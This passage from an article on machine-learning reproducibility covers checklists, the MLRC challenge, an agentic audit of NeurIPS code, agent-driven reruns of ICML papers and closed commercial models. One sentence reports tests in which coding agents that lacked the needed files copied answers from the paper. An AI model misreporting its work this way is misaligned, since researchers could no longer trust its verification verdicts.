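ICLR, another large conference, encourages authors to add a short reproducibility statement that points to the parts of the paper, appendix and code needed to reproduce the results. The statement has no fixed questions, so its usefulness depends on what the authors include. The flow-matching paper with one result file per seed has such a statement, which names the exact scoring programs.

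Checklists may lead to more code sharing. Gundersen and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Pineau and colleagues, which found that public code became more common at ICML and NeurIPS after the first checklist. This was a before-and-after comparison, and attitudes to open code were already changing, so the checklist may not have caused the increase. Nobody seems to have measured whether checklists make results easier to reproduce.

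Public code can also be incomplete. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an AI agent compare 100 randomly chosen papers from that conference with their code. Of these, 87 had released code, and the agent could find the code behind every result it traced for only 8 papers. It reported 609 discrepancies, mostly missing code and mismatches between a paper's description and its code.

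Eleven researchers checked 120 of these findings and judged 1.7% of them wrong, or 10% if trivial findings also count as wrong. The findings are therefore mostly real, but the check didn't measure how many problems the agent missed. The 8% may be somewhat low, because an agent can fail to find code that exists. A discrepancy doesn't mean the result is false, since Gundersen and colleagues reproduced most of the papers whose code had gaps.

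In *Croissant Tasks*, Benjelloun, Bianco and colleagues (2026) propose a standard machine-readable format for describing evaluations, because checklists and manual checks take too much work to keep up with the number of papers.

### The reproducibility challenge

Replications have had few places to appear because they offer no new method or record score. Joelle Pineau started the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge in 2018 to change this. Participants choose a published paper, try to reproduce it and write up the result. Matosevic and colleagues' report came from the 2019 edition, called the NeurIPS Reproducibility Challenge. Its rules let participants rerun only a paper's baselines, partly because authors don't always tune baselines as carefully as their own model. Rerunning the baselines is often the easiest useful way to check a ranking.

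In 2026 the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge became an official NeurIPS track. According to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, a report must first pass review at the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research, and a careful failure to reproduce a result counts as much as a success. The challenge's own page, *MLRC 2026* (2026), lists 16 accepted papers, which their authors will present in Sydney on December 10. They include Mathew and colleagues' replication and Iversen and colleagues' audit, which won the best paper award.

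The conference accepts thousands of papers each year, so sixteen reports are few, and two of the original papers have two reports each. The challenge is therefore better at training people and setting standards than at checking rankings. *Position* (2025) proposes a more direct remedy, a conference track for refutations and critiques. It argues that flawed papers, especially ones that win prizes, waste the time of everyone who builds on them.

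### Reruns by AI agents

AI agents have made much larger efforts possible. From July 15 to August 2, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data sets, ran an open contest to reproduce papers from that year's ICML conference with coding agents. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 people took part and examined 2,226 papers. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one false or contested claim in 23%. In total, 266 papers (12%) passed in full.

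In 242 cases, different teams reached conflicting results on the same paper. A single agent's verdict is therefore weak evidence, whether it confirms or disputes a paper. Dong and colleagues describe one case where the organizers withdrew a claim that a paper was wrong, because the rerun had compared running times in different units. They also cite tests where agents that lacked the necessary files sometimes copied the answer from the paper.

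Dong and colleagues combined an agent with human review at STAI-X 2026, a small conference. The agent checked 133 tables and figures in 36 papers, starting from the authors' notes on what the code could reproduce. It succeeded with 48 and failed with 85. In 68 of the failures, the agent identified no need for a request to the authors, for example because they had already stated that the data were private or the full run too long. After human review, authors received 20 requests about ten papers. Reviewers eventually closed all 20, although some results remained unverified.

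Long training runs are the main obstacle to rerunning image-generator experiments. At another 2026 conference, MLSys, an agent sometimes read the training logs that authors supplied instead of repeating the training. A reader can use a log to check the number of steps, the learning rate at each step and the seed, which papers most often leave out, but would have to train again to find out what a second seed would score.

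### Recipes that companies keep private

Outside researchers can't rerun the training of many commercial models because the developers haven't published the recipe. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave benchmark scores but withheld the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. Without the training length or schedule, outsiders can't tell whether such a model beats another because of a better method, more data or more computing.

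NeurIPS allows papers about closed models. Authors don't have to release code, but they must offer some reasonable way to check the results, such as access to a hosted model. Hosted access is enough to check a score, as long as the company keeps the same version available. Gundersen and colleagues object that outsiders still can't find out what caused an effect when the code and training data are secret.

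A team can fairly include a closed model in a table that compares finished products if it scores every product itself on the same day with the same settings. A closed model doesn't belong in a table that ranks training methods, because that table needs at least the training length, learning-rate schedule and tuning for every row.
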